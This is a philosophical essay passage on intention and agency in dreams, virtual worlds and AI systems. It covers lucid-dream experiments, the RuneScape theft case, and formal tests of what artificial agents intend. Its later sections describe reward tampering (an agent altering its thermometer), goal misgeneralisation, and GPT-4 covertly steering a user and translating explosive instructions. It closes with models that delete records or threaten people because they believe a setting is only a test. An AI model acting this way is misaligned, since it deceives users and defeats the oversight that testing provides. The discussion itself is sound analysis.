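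Sosa thinks that dreaming is a kind of imagining. He distinguishes what happens *in* a dream from what happens *while* someone dreams. It may thunder outside while the woman dreams, without any thunder in her dream, and a lion may chase her in her dream when no real lion is chasing her. Likewise, if she decides in her dream to run, it doesn't follow that she decides anything while she is dreaming. Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, explains that for Sosa dreamed decisions and intentions are merely imagined. On this view, if the woman dreams of flipping a switch, she has not even tried to flip one.

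Norman Malcolm drew a similar distinction in 1959. He argued that having thoughts in a dream doesn't mean having them while asleep, just as climbing a mountain in a dream doesn't mean climbing one while asleep. But Malcolm denied that dreams are experiences at all, a view few philosophers now accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015). Sosa agrees that a dreamer doesn't have the experiences she dreams of having, but he thinks she imagines them. So in his view, thoughts do pass through her mind while she sleeps, although she doesn't affirm them or form intentions.

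One of Sosa's arguments concerns the beliefs and intentions that people keep while they sleep. A woman who has fallen asleep still knows where she left her shoes, and she still intends to stay in bed until morning and go to the library the next day. It is hard to see how she could believe that she is in bed and also believe that a lion is chasing her across a plain. Sosa points out a weakness in this argument. People can sincerely reject a prejudice that they still hold, so a dreamer might consciously judge that there is a lion while keeping her stored belief that she is in bed.

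Jonathan Ichikawa adds that dream beliefs don't come from perception, don't lead to action, and are picked up and dropped without any revision. Paralysis is another explanation for the lack of action. In REM sleep, the stage from which people most often report dreams, the muscles lose almost all their tone. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder don't have this paralysis and may run or fight off a dreamed attacker while asleep. The dreams they report often match what they did. So a healthy sleeper might also act on a dreamed decision if her muscles could respond. This doesn't refute Ichikawa, because people can also act on what they only imagine, as a child does when she holds a banana to her ear and pretends it is a phone.

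*Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory* (Gregory, 2024) gives two further reasons to think that dreams consist of imagining. Things can seem true in a dream although the dreamer doesn't see or hear them, and a dream's story can skip long stretches of time. Both are easy to explain if dreaming is like making up a story. But people with aphantasia, who can't form images at will, often still dream, so dreamers probably don't produce the scenery on purpose, though they might still make real choices about what to do in it.

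### Augustine's clear conscience

Sosa also argues from guilt. He quotes a passage of the *Confessions* in which Augustine complains that sexual images have little power over him when he is awake but lead him in dreams to pleasure and even consent. Augustine asks God whether he is not himself at such times. Sometimes he remembers his resolve in the dream and resists. When he doesn't, he wakes with a clear conscience because he thinks he didn't do it, though he regrets that it happened in him.

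If Augustine really consented in his dream, lying still in bed would not excuse him, just as a man who has decided to commit a crime is not innocent merely because sudden paralysis stops him. Sleep might make people less responsible for what they choose, as drink and drugs can. But Sosa thinks dreamers are not responsible at all for what they do in dreams, any more than a storyteller is guilty of the crimes he commits as a character in his own story. He concludes that dreamers don't really choose.

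This conclusion goes too far. Someone whose drink a stranger has secretly drugged may make choices and be entirely blameless for them. Vasubandhu, who thought that sleep weakens the mind, could likewise excuse a dreamer while accepting that she has intentions. Julia Driver instead takes the absurdity of blaming dreamers to count against the view that only intentions and motives make an action right or wrong, and in favour of considering effects as well, since a dreamed murder kills nobody. But she admits that dreams may not always be morally harmless, and anyone who considered only effects would have to acquit the paralysed criminal too.

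Augustine's report raises another difficulty for Sosa. If Augustine sometimes resists temptation because he remembers a resolution he made while awake, a real intention seems to be operating in the dream. Sosa can answer that Augustine only dreamed that he remembered and resisted. What Augustine says the next morning can't show which account is right, because he would say the same thing on either one.

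### Eight minus six

Some dreamers have signalled to researchers while still asleep. In a *lucid dream* the dreamer knows that she is dreaming and can often partly control what happens. Because a dreamer's eyes can still move, Keith Hearne in 1978 and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues in 1981 had lucid dreamers look left and right in a pattern agreed on beforehand. The movements showed up on recordings of the sleepers' eyes.

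Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, went further by asking dreamers questions they could not have known in advance. Four teams, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, worked with 36 people over 57 sessions. Some participants were experienced lucid dreamers, others were beginners, and one had narcolepsy, which let him reach REM sleep in about a minute. All had practised the signals while awake.

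One American participant, a 19-year-old man, had only had two lucid dreams before the study. During a 90-minute daytime nap he signalled that he was dreaming, and an experimenter asked him for eight minus six. Within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. When the experimenter repeated the question, he gave the same answer. The man with narcolepsy answered yes-or-no questions by tensing one facial muscle for yes and another for no.

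In 26% of the sessions, participants signalled that they were lucid. The researchers compared these participants' responses with those of people in REM sleep who neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards.

| Response | 158 attempts in lucid dreams | 379 attempts in other REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Unclear | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| None | 60.1% | 96.6% |

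The 29 correct answers in lucid dreams came from only six people, but they were probably not lucky guesses. The arithmetic problems had at least four possible answers, so people who were guessing should have been wrong about three times as often as they were right, but there were only five wrong answers. The participants also seem to have been asleep. Three experts who did not know when the questions were asked all agreed that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. However, Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that parts of a brain may be awake while others sleep, which the standard tests might miss.

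Sosa can accommodate some of this. He accepts that people keep their intentions when they fall asleep, and these participants had gone to sleep intending to answer questions. Perhaps they were carrying out that earlier intention when they signalled, and formed no new one in the dream. But the American could not have intended beforehand to answer "two". He had to take in the question, subtract, and move his eyes twice rather than three times. It is hard to see how he could have done that without deciding to. So at least some lucid dreamers form intentions and act on them while they dream.

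It is less clear what a lucid dreamer does when she flips a dreamed switch. When she looks left in the dream, her real eyes turn left, but when she moves her dreamed hand, her real hand stays still. Martin Dresler and colleagues found that dreamed movement activates the sensorimotor cortex. Yaffe counts someone as trying if her intention sets off the normal process of moving, and so might say that the dreamer has tried to move her real hand. But she knows that hand is in bed, and she may not want to move it. Perhaps she intends only for the dreamed room to light up. If it lights up because she decided that it would, she has succeeded in the same way as someone who sets out to picture a lit room and does.

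The experiments provide much less evidence about ordinary dreams. Nearly all the non-lucid sleepers failed to answer, but they may not have heard the question or may have been busy with something else in the dream. The most interesting exception is a German participant who correctly answered "five minus two" and said afterwards, "I am not aware that I am dreaming." The participant had dreamed of lying in bed in the sleep laboratory, solving problems that came as blinking lights or beeps.

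In this case, the participant carried out an intention without knowing that they were asleep. But the dream closely matched reality, since the participant really was in bed in the laboratory with a problem to solve. They could have formed the intention the evening before and kept it while asleep, as Sosa would expect. The case therefore doesn't show that someone who flees from a dreamed lion really intends to run.

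### Running without legs

People who enter a virtual world are awake and usually know where they are, so nobody doubts that they have intentions, but there is disagreement about what they do. In LibreTexts' *Virtual Selves*, Velleman discusses Second Life, an online world in which each user controls a humanlike figure called an *avatar*. A quadriplegic whose avatar has just crossed a field may say, "I ran all the way." He hasn't run, because running requires using one's legs. He may also seem to be only pretending to have done something, like a child who rocks a doll and says it is her baby.

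Velleman agrees that the running is fictional, but he thinks the man really is the one who does it. As Velleman puts it, the man "literally performs fictional actions".

His argument rests on how virtual worlds differ from games of make-believe. A child can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship just by saying so, but a Second Life user who wants a ship has to have his avatar build or buy one. A make-believe island contains only what the children have put there, whereas a virtual island may have a cave that no player has found, and a player has to send his avatar to look for it. Children invent feelings for their pirates, while players themselves are curious about the cave and want the ship.

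Players control their avatars much as they control their bodies. A beginner intends to press certain keys and so make his avatar walk. With practice he stops thinking about the keys and simply intends to walk. Velleman compares him to a tennis player, who will miss if she tries to make her racket hit the ball. She has to treat the racket as part of her arm and hit the ball with it.

This is good evidence that players are guided by their own beliefs and desires and that they are the agents of something, but it doesn't show that what they do is a fictional action. A simpler description is that the man really presses keys and moves an image across a screen, and so makes it true in the fiction that he runs. Velleman rejects this description because it leaves out the direct relation he sees between a real person and a fictional action, and because skilled players don't intend to press keys. But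 people's intentions don't always match what they do. Pyare Shivpuri, for example, intended to deal in drugs but actually dealt in vegetable matter.

### Digital lamps and make-believe lamps

David Chalmers treats actions in virtual worlds as real, not fictional, in most cases. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. On this view, a woman in a headset who turns on a virtual lamp really changes something in the computer. In a Futures Podcast interview, *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he says that what goes on in virtual reality is "perfectly real". He does count some things as fictional, such as a spell cast by an avatar playing a wizard, but he still considers the avatar and its movements real.

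But a real digital object need not be a real lamp. Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, replies that virtual worlds copy only selected features of things. A virtual lamp can brighten a virtual room, but it won't help the woman read the newspaper on her lap. Dharmakīrti's test is whether a thing does what people want from it, and by that test the virtual lamp is a lamp for only some purposes.

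People can genuinely talk, promise, buy things, do sums and play chess in a virtual world, because none of these actions requires a particular sort of body. Running and eating do, so people can't do them there. The claim that virtual actions are real is therefore defensible for chess but not for running, where the most that really happens is that a digital figure changes position.

McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, reject both a weak and a strong form of Chalmers's realism. They defend a kind of *fictionalism* based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. For Walton, a *prop* is a real thing that guides what people imagine, as a doll guides a child to imagine a baby. *Valuable fictions*, a later Collège de France talk that builds on their work, describes virtual things as posits in games of make-believe guided by real digital props. On this view, there is no virtual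 lamp, but something in the computer prompts the user to imagine one.

Both sides accept that she moves her hand and that the computer changes as a result, so both can say that she acts and has an effect outside her mind. They disagree about whether the thing she changes *is* the lamp or only stands for it. Chalmers has to explain which simulated things count as objects, since an astronomer's computer may simulate a galaxy and few people would count that galaxy among the things that exist. *The Virtual as the Digital*, his reply to critics, takes up questions about digital objects and data structures. McDonnell and Wildman don't face that difficulty, but they have to say that a player who spends an hour looking for a virtual lamp is looking for something that doesn't exist.

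The debate continues, and Seong Soo Park's *In Defense of Realism About Virtual Objects* (2025) supports Chalmers's position. Perhaps each view suits different cases. It is easier to treat a simulation as a toy for the imagination when someone visits it through a headset for an hour than when people have lived in it all their lives and have never seen any other lamps.

### The amulet and the mask

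In 2007 two teenagers in the Netherlands attacked a 13-year-old boy to get an amulet and a mask he had won in RuneScape, an online fantasy game. According to ABC News' *RuneScape* (2012), they beat him and threatened him with a knife until he logged on and "dropped" the items so they could pick them up. As the law blog Madisonian pointed out, this was clearly assault, and the only issue was whether it was also theft.

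A district court decided that taking the amulet and mask was theft because virtual goods are goods under Dutch law (Koster, *Netherlands say virtual goods are property*). A defence lawyer argued that the items were not tangible or material and, unlike electricity, had no economic value. In January 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of one of the attackers and ordered him to do 144 hours of community service. The court held that the items had value for the boy because of "the time and energy he invested" in winning them (Claims Journal's *Online Game Theft Earns Real-World Conviction* (2012)).

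Chalmers's view fits the verdict easily. The amulet was a digital object, the boy had it, and the attackers took it from him. Presumably the game's computers only changed a record of whose amulet it was, but a bank transfer is similar, and people can steal from bank accounts.

A fictionalist can't explain the theft as directly, because she thinks there was no amulet. There was no theft in the fiction either, where one character put something down and another picked it up. Lodder's *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* notes that the rules of RuneScape don't allow players to steal. But a fictionalist can look for the theft outside the game. A child who snatches another's doll has stolen a doll, although nobody has stolen a baby. Similarly, the attackers deprived the boy of the use of a digital prop that he had spent hours winning.

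Velleman could say that the boy really performed the fictional action of dropping an amulet, and did so because he was threatened with a real knife. His account also makes sense of the attackers' motive, since he thinks players can want virtual things for their own sake, not only for the money they might fetch on eBay. Like the fictionalist, though, he would have to look outside the game for the crime, because dropping things and picking them up are innocent moves within the game.

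So all three views can support the conviction. The Supreme Court's reason doesn't favour any of them, because the boy's hours of play were real whatever the amulet was. That reason may not be enough by itself to show theft. Lodder objects that the producer of the game owns the items and has lost nothing. That might be a reason to call the crime something else, but it doesn't mean that the boy lost nothing. Strikwerda's *Theft of virtual items in online multiplayer computer games* (2012) separates the question of whether anyone *can* steal a virtual item from whether the criminal law should treat this as theft.

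What the players have agreed to also matters. If RuneScape had allowed pickpocketing and another player had taken the amulet that way, the computers would have made the same change and the boy would have lost the same hours of work, but he would have had no more reason to complain than a chess player who loses a knight.

### Alone and in company

If the boy had been playing alone offline, with an amulet that only his own computer kept track of, the attackers could not have taken it for use in their own game. They could still have harmed him by deleting his saved game, but nothing he did inside the game could have harmed anyone else. Robbing a software-controlled shopkeeper, for example, would have taken nothing from anybody.

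In a shared virtual world, other people control many of the figures a player meets. Velleman calls such a figure a "chimerical creature", with a fictional body and a real mind. Whatever a virtual body is, the person who controls it can feel insulted, comforted or afraid. So a player who doubts that virtual objects are real still has a reason to care about what she does with them.

Critics of fictionalism ask how groping someone's avatar on a social platform can be a real wrong if everything in virtual reality is make-believe. Nader (2024), in *Virtual fictional actions*, replies on the fictionalists' behalf that virtual actions happen within the fiction and that users take part in it as characters or actors. The comparison with actors seems promising, because an actor who humiliates a colleague during a scene really wrongs her and can't excuse himself by saying that the play is fictional.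 A realist would say that the offender did something to a digital body, but on either view the person controlling the avatar suffers.

Players can also be wrong about whether a person controls the figure they are dealing with, since, as Velleman notes, good software may make it hard to tell. Suppose that a player spends an evening consoling what seems to be a lonely stranger but is only a program. She has acted kindly, but she has comforted no one. Suppose that another player abuses a figure he takes for software, and a real woman reads what he writes. He has insulted her without meaning to insult anyone, much as the man who turned on the light alerted a prowler without meaning to.

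Most dreamers are like someone playing a game alone, in that their actions in the dream don't reach anyone else. If a woman quarrels with her sister in a dream, her sister doesn't hear it. But a few of the sleepers whom Konkoly and colleagues studied were in contact with an experimenter while they dreamed. Some of them heard the experimenter's words as if over a radio in the dream. The radio was imagined, but the experimenter had really asked a question and was waiting by the bed for the answer.

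## How artificial agents aim at represented outcomes

A player who consoles a lonely stranger in a virtual world may be talking to a program designed to keep her playing. People would naturally say that the program is trying to keep her there, though they wouldn't say the same of a recording that keeps someone listening. Computer scientists have proposed ways to tell which systems are trying to bring about an outcome, and which outcome, without first settling whether those systems have minds.

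### Testing a thermostat

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe doesn't fit, even if it reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

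The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse picks a direction, but the floor is icy, so it slips the other way a quarter of the time. If it picks right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it picks left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that is an agent will pick right, but will switch to left if the cheese is usually on the left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips, because picking left is then more likely to take it to the right-hand square.

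The same method shows what the mouse's goal is. If its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a way to get the cheese. But the result depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

The mouse has to be aware of each change, for instance by learning from repeated trials. If somebody moves the cheese once without the mouse knowing, it will go the wrong way, but this doesn't count against its being an agent. The woman in the dark room passes the test for the same reason. She flipped a useless switch, but she would have fetched a torch if she had known the bulb was dead. The paralysed woman passes too, because the test concerns what a system *would* do and doesn't require its action to have any effect on a particular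 occasion.

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The installer plays a similar part in Dretske's account of a thermostat.

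Many computer programs are in the same position as the thermostat. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and receives a number, called the *reward signal*, that measures how well it has done. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, usually stays fixed after training, so the program would need retraining to adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the finished policy generally isn't.

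It is odd to count months of laboratory training as part of an agent. The verdict also depends on the policy being unable to adapt by itself, because a finished program that could read a note about the new cooler and change its behavior would pass the test on its own.

### If it were going to happen anyway

An agent's action usually has many effects, and the agent intends only some of them. To identify these, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, suggest asking what the agent would have done if an effect had been guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he would have received the money anyway, he would have had no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car would have been destroyed anyway, he would still have started the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the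 car, even though he knew that he would.

The same test works with numbers. Suppose a warm room is worth 10 to a heating system and running the heater costs 1. Heating the room gets the system 9, and doing nothing gets it 0. If the room were going to be warm anyway, doing nothing would get it 10, which is at least as good as 9, so the system intends to warm the room. The heater also hums, but if only the hum were guaranteed, doing nothing would still get 0, so the system doesn't intend the hum.

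In the formal definition, *π* is the policy that the agent follows, *π̂* is an alternative policy, and *U* stands for the numbers that measure how good things are for the agent. An agent intentionally causes the outcomes in a set *Y* if, for some alternative policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the total the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the total it would expect from the alternative policy if, in a set of circumstances *W*, the outcomes in *Y* were fixed as they would have been under *π*. For the heating system, the left side is 9 and the right side is 10.

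*Y* and *W* must also be minimal, so that leaving anything out of either would make the inequality fail. Otherwise, the hum could be added to the warmth and both would count as intended. *Y* can contain several outcomes because agents sometimes act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and any one of these would be worth the money to her. If only the tax saving were guaranteed even if she kept the money, she would still have two reasons to give. Keeping the money becomes just as good only when all three outcomes are guaranteed, so she intends all three.

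Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome. Roughly, this means that both occurred and that the outcome would not have occurred without the decision. So an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. The requirement that *W* be minimal excludes circumstances in which the outcome would be the same under the alternative policy, because fixing the outcome there changes nothing.

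A video service may use an algorithm that chooses videos to maximise the time people spend watching. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gets the highest possible score. But it can't make her fall asleep, so it doesn't intend the resulting viewing time. An earlier definition of intention by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner implausibly implies that this is the only viewing time the algorithm intends.

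### When the agent's model is wrong

These results require causation only in the agent's own model of the world. In the woman's model, the switch controls the light, and she would not have used it if the light had been about to come on anyway. The definition therefore implies that she "intentionally causes" the light to come on, even though the bulb is dead and the room stays dark.

This wording is misleading, since she has not caused any light. The definition makes better sense as an account of the intention *with which* she acts. Ward and colleagues introduce it that way, and they agree that intent should not depend on success. A gambler who thinks his lucky hat controls the roulette ball can intend to make it land on red. The proof shows only that he couldn't intend this if he believed the hat made no difference.

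The definition therefore conflicts with Ludwig's view that a man can intend to lift a stone he is sure he can't lift. It fits Davidson's example of a man making ten carbon copies, because under the definition an agent can intend an outcome that it thinks is merely possible.

Ward and colleagues also discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian.

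This seems to be the right verdict, but Louis's ignorance is only part of the reason for it. Suppose he had recognised his uncle in the road, and the sight had made his hands shake so badly that he hit him. His model would then have been correct, but he still wouldn't have killed his uncle intentionally, just as Davidson's climber didn't let go of the rope intentionally. The definition can exclude this case only because it applies to decisions, and losing control of a car isn't one. But it doesn't explain how to tell a decision from a loss of control.

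### Trying out actions in a model

Some machines contain a *world model*, which is a part that predicts what would follow from each of the machine's possible actions. Engineers usually create one by training a neural network on recordings. In the simplest way of using it, the machine

1. considers several possible actions,
2. uses the model to predict what each would lead to,
3. gives each predicted outcome a score, and
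4. carries out the action with the best score.

An artificial agent can choose an action by scoring the imagined consequences of its options, take it, observe what happened, and start again. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes robots that choose actions this way.

If the heating system worked like this, it would predict that turning on the heater would make the room warm and that leaving it off would make the room cold. Its prediction of a warm room would then make it turn on the heater, much as the thought of a lit room moves the woman's hand. Kenton and colleagues mention Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that agents are ways for the future to influence the past through a model of the future. Strictly, the model does the influencing, and it may be wrong about the future.

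A machine can also practise in its world model during training, so that its policy comes to reflect the outcomes of many imagined attempts. *World Models* (2026) explains that the machine can then act quickly because it doesn't have to search through its options each time.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer 4 that learned in this way. Its task was to get diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. This takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which Dreamer 4 had to choose based on the picture on the screen. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to get diamonds within 100 million steps of playing the game. Dreamer 4 could not play while it was learning and had only recordings to learn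 from.

Dreamer 4's training had three stages. First, it learned to predict how recorded videos of the game would continue, given the player's actions. Only a small part of the video needed a record of those actions. Next, it learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict the rewards for each task. Finally, it practised in its world model, starting each imagined attempt from a recorded scene. The policy chose an action, the model predicted the next picture, and these steps repeated while another part of the network predicted the rewards. Dreamer 4 became more likely to choose actions that turned out better than expected and less likely to choose those that turned out worse. A penalty kept it from straying too far from what it had learned by imitation.

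Hafner and colleagues also prevented the task from directly influencing the model's predictions. Otherwise, the model might have learned that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and then predicted a diamond just because finding one was the task, much as a person might imagine that wishing for something brings it about. In Dreamer 4, the agent can change the imagined future only by choosing a different action.

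Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from a fixed set of recordings, and that it did substantially better than VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, with 100 times less data. Chalmers and his critics would disagree about whether a Minecraft diamond is a real object, but it is at least part of the game and not only of Dreamer 4's model of it. Dreamer 4 used imagined diamonds to learn to get the ones in the game.

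### When imagined outcomes don't match real ones

A machine that practises in an inaccurate model may learn behaviour that works only in that model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the model's errors affect the choice of the next action when it is used for planning, but become part of the policy when it is used for training. Errors also build up over a long imagined sequence. *DexWAC* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, limits this by keeping the sequences short and starting each one from a real observation.

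*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares robots trained in two world models, WorldSync and a rival that predicts the effects of actions less faithfully. Robots that practised in WorldSync went from 40% to 60% success at packing boxes, while those that practised in the rival model stayed at 40%. At collecting pens, practice in WorldSync raised success from 72% to 88%, while practice in the rival lowered it to 64%. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so a gain of 20 points is only five more successes and could be chance. But on all four tasks, the robots trained in WorldSync improved and ended with higher success rates than those trained in the rival.

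The robot in *GreenWAM* (2026) generates a video of what it predicts will happen while it chooses its actions, and researchers can watch this video. In scenes with random changes, the robot succeeded 85% of the time when its predictions were most accurate and 27% of the time when they were least accurate. Accurate predictions were still associated with twice as many successes when the researchers judged them by the first 100 steps alone, which makes it less likely that the predictions went wrong because the robot was already failing. The link could also arise because some scenes are harder both to predict and to act in.

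Accurate predictions don't guarantee success, however. In one failed attempt to arrange blocks, the robot correctly predicted that they would end up in the wrong order and put them in that order anyway. Perhaps it had learned what its actions would do without learning which result to aim for.

Sometimes a robot's plan is right but its movements don't carry it out. Anscombe would say the mistake is in the performance. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a training method that uses feedback from a world model to align a robot's actions with its own visual plan. The robot's average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%.

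### The room and the thermometer

A machine also needs a way to score the outcomes it predicts. The heating system's designers want the room to be warm, but the system can detect warmth only through a thermometer. Suppose it can run the heater, which subtracts 1 point from its score, or alter the thermometer to always read high, which subtracts nothing. The designers could award 10 points either for a warm room or for a high reading.

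| Action | Scored by the room | Scored by the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Run the heater | 9 | 9 |
| Alter the thermometer | 0 | 10 |

A system scored on the room's temperature will run the heater, but one scored on the thermometer's reading will alter the thermometer and leave the room cold. The second system need not be mistaken, because its world model may correctly predict that the room will stay cold.

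Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme version of this problem in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes, and argued that an agent that maximises its reward signal would use the box, which is something like Nozick's experience machine.

In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished between tampering with the rule that calculates the reward and tampering with the information that the rule uses. An agent that judges every possible future by its present rule has no reason to change the rule. It can still have a reason to alter the thermometer, because doing so leaves the rule unchanged. To solve this problem, the designers would have to base the score on what the agent predicts about the room.

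As long as the system can't alter the thermometer, nobody can tell from watching it whether it aims at warmth or at high readings, since it runs the heater in either case. Ward and colleagues' test would distinguish these aims by having the system learn that the thermometer is stuck at a high reading. The system will then turn the heater off if it aims at high readings, but leave the heater on if it aims at warmth. The father whose daughter might have been on the bus faced a similar test when somebody offered him a tablet that would convince him she was safe.

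A machine's training doesn't show what it aims at, because a machine that learned from rewards need not be pursuing them. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the far right, although going there no longer earned any reward. It had learned to go to the end of the level, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was.

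Basing a score on a model may not stop a system from aiming to influence people. In a separate 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues considered content recommendation services, which may push people towards more extreme opinions because such people's clicks are easier to predict. They proposed scoring a service by the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of her actual clicks, so that the service would have no reason to change her opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model comes from. If its makers base it on records of how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the model's predictions, and therefore what the service recommends. By their test, the service is still influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its score is based only on a model.

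### What GPT-4 did when the outcome was certain

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it that its goal was to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting if the user suggested an apple, but agreed if the user had already suggested a banana. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first, then hinted at the fruit again. By the test, it intended the user to say both words, but "monkey" only as a means to "banana".

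In another example, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that it intended its first answer to get him to seek help.

The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, the mention may have led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Under either explanation, the added sentence did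 more than guarantee an outcome, and the same could be true of the other prompts.

These few demonstrations with an old model don't measure how often such behavior occurs, but they do show that GPT-4 could adapt to new information without further training, which the thermostat could not do. It remains unclear whether GPT-4 aimed at the state of affairs itself or only at a sign of it. One could test this by telling GPT-4 that the transcript would record the word "banana" whatever the user said, and seeing whether it kept hinting.

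### Whether such systems have intentions at all

An AI system may pass a test for intention without having any intentions. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. He thinks an agent must have its own intention, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative it could have chosen, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. In his view, people set the "intentions" of AI systems from outside, and the systems' behaviour is deterministic except where developers have added randomness. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers modify it, as they would any other tool.

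*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an intentional agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour well. List thinks free will also requires alternatives to choose from, and intentional states that make the difference to what the agent does. Some of Kim's critics used the same idea of making a difference to defend mental causation. List points out that people are made of mindless cells, so being made of mindless parts can't rule out free will. He does not claim that any existing AI system meets his conditions.

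Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation is hard to reconcile with world models. Researchers can turn the predictions of the robot in *GreenWAM* into pictures, and the accuracy of these pictures helps predict whether the robot will succeed. Rehak could reply that the pictures represent something only to the researchers. But on Dretske's account, learning can make a state represent something to the system itself, and training may well do this for a robot.

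Rehak's objection that artificial systems get their goals from outside also seems weak. A soldier can intentionally carry out someone else's order, and nobody chooses to be hungry. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Dias Ferreira (2026) counts some systems as autonomous agents even if their goals first came from outside. He thinks agency depends on how perception, intent, a sense of what matters, constraints and feedback organise a system's behaviour over time. But the thermostat example gives Rehak some support. If a system can't adapt without its makers, as many policies can't once their training ends, much of its apparent purpose is theirs.

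His requirement of a conscious decision is harder to assess because no test of behaviour could show that a system meets it. The system might behave the same way without being conscious. The requirement would also mean that people act intentionally less often than they think. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose, usually without consciously deciding to.

The two sides may also mean different things by "intention". Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts, while Bratman was interested in lasting plans. GPT-4 steered a user towards "monkey" to get to "banana", but this doesn't show that it could stick to a plan for a week. Dias Ferreira says that a language model can reason fluently without lasting commitments. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in the way their definition assumes.

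Rehak also worries that talk of agency distracts from the companies and authorities that build and use these systems. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), treats intention as useful for assigning responsibility. It proposes measures of a system's agency and intention that investigators can apply after the system has caused harm. But finding that a system had an intention would not clear the people who built or used it. A man who trains his dog to attack visitors is responsible when it bites one, even if the dog intended to bite.

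## When artificial agents misjudge whether outcomes are real

An artificial agent can correctly predict the result of its action and still be wrong about whether that result is real. A language model working as an agent writes *tool calls*, short pieces of text that other software carries out, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. Developers test these models in simulated offices and computer networks, where software accepts the same calls and sends back the same kinds of reply, but no email reaches anyone. Whether the setting is real or simulated, the model receives only text or images. The woman in the headset can take it off to see which lamp she has lit, but a model can only make more calls and read more replies.

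The model acts on information about its setting, and that information may be wrong.

| | The setting is real | The setting is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **The model takes it to be real** | It deletes a company's records, and takes them to be a company's records | It threatens a person who doesn't exist |
| **The model takes it to be simulated** | It deletes a company's records as part of a supposed exercise | It completes an exercise as an exercise |

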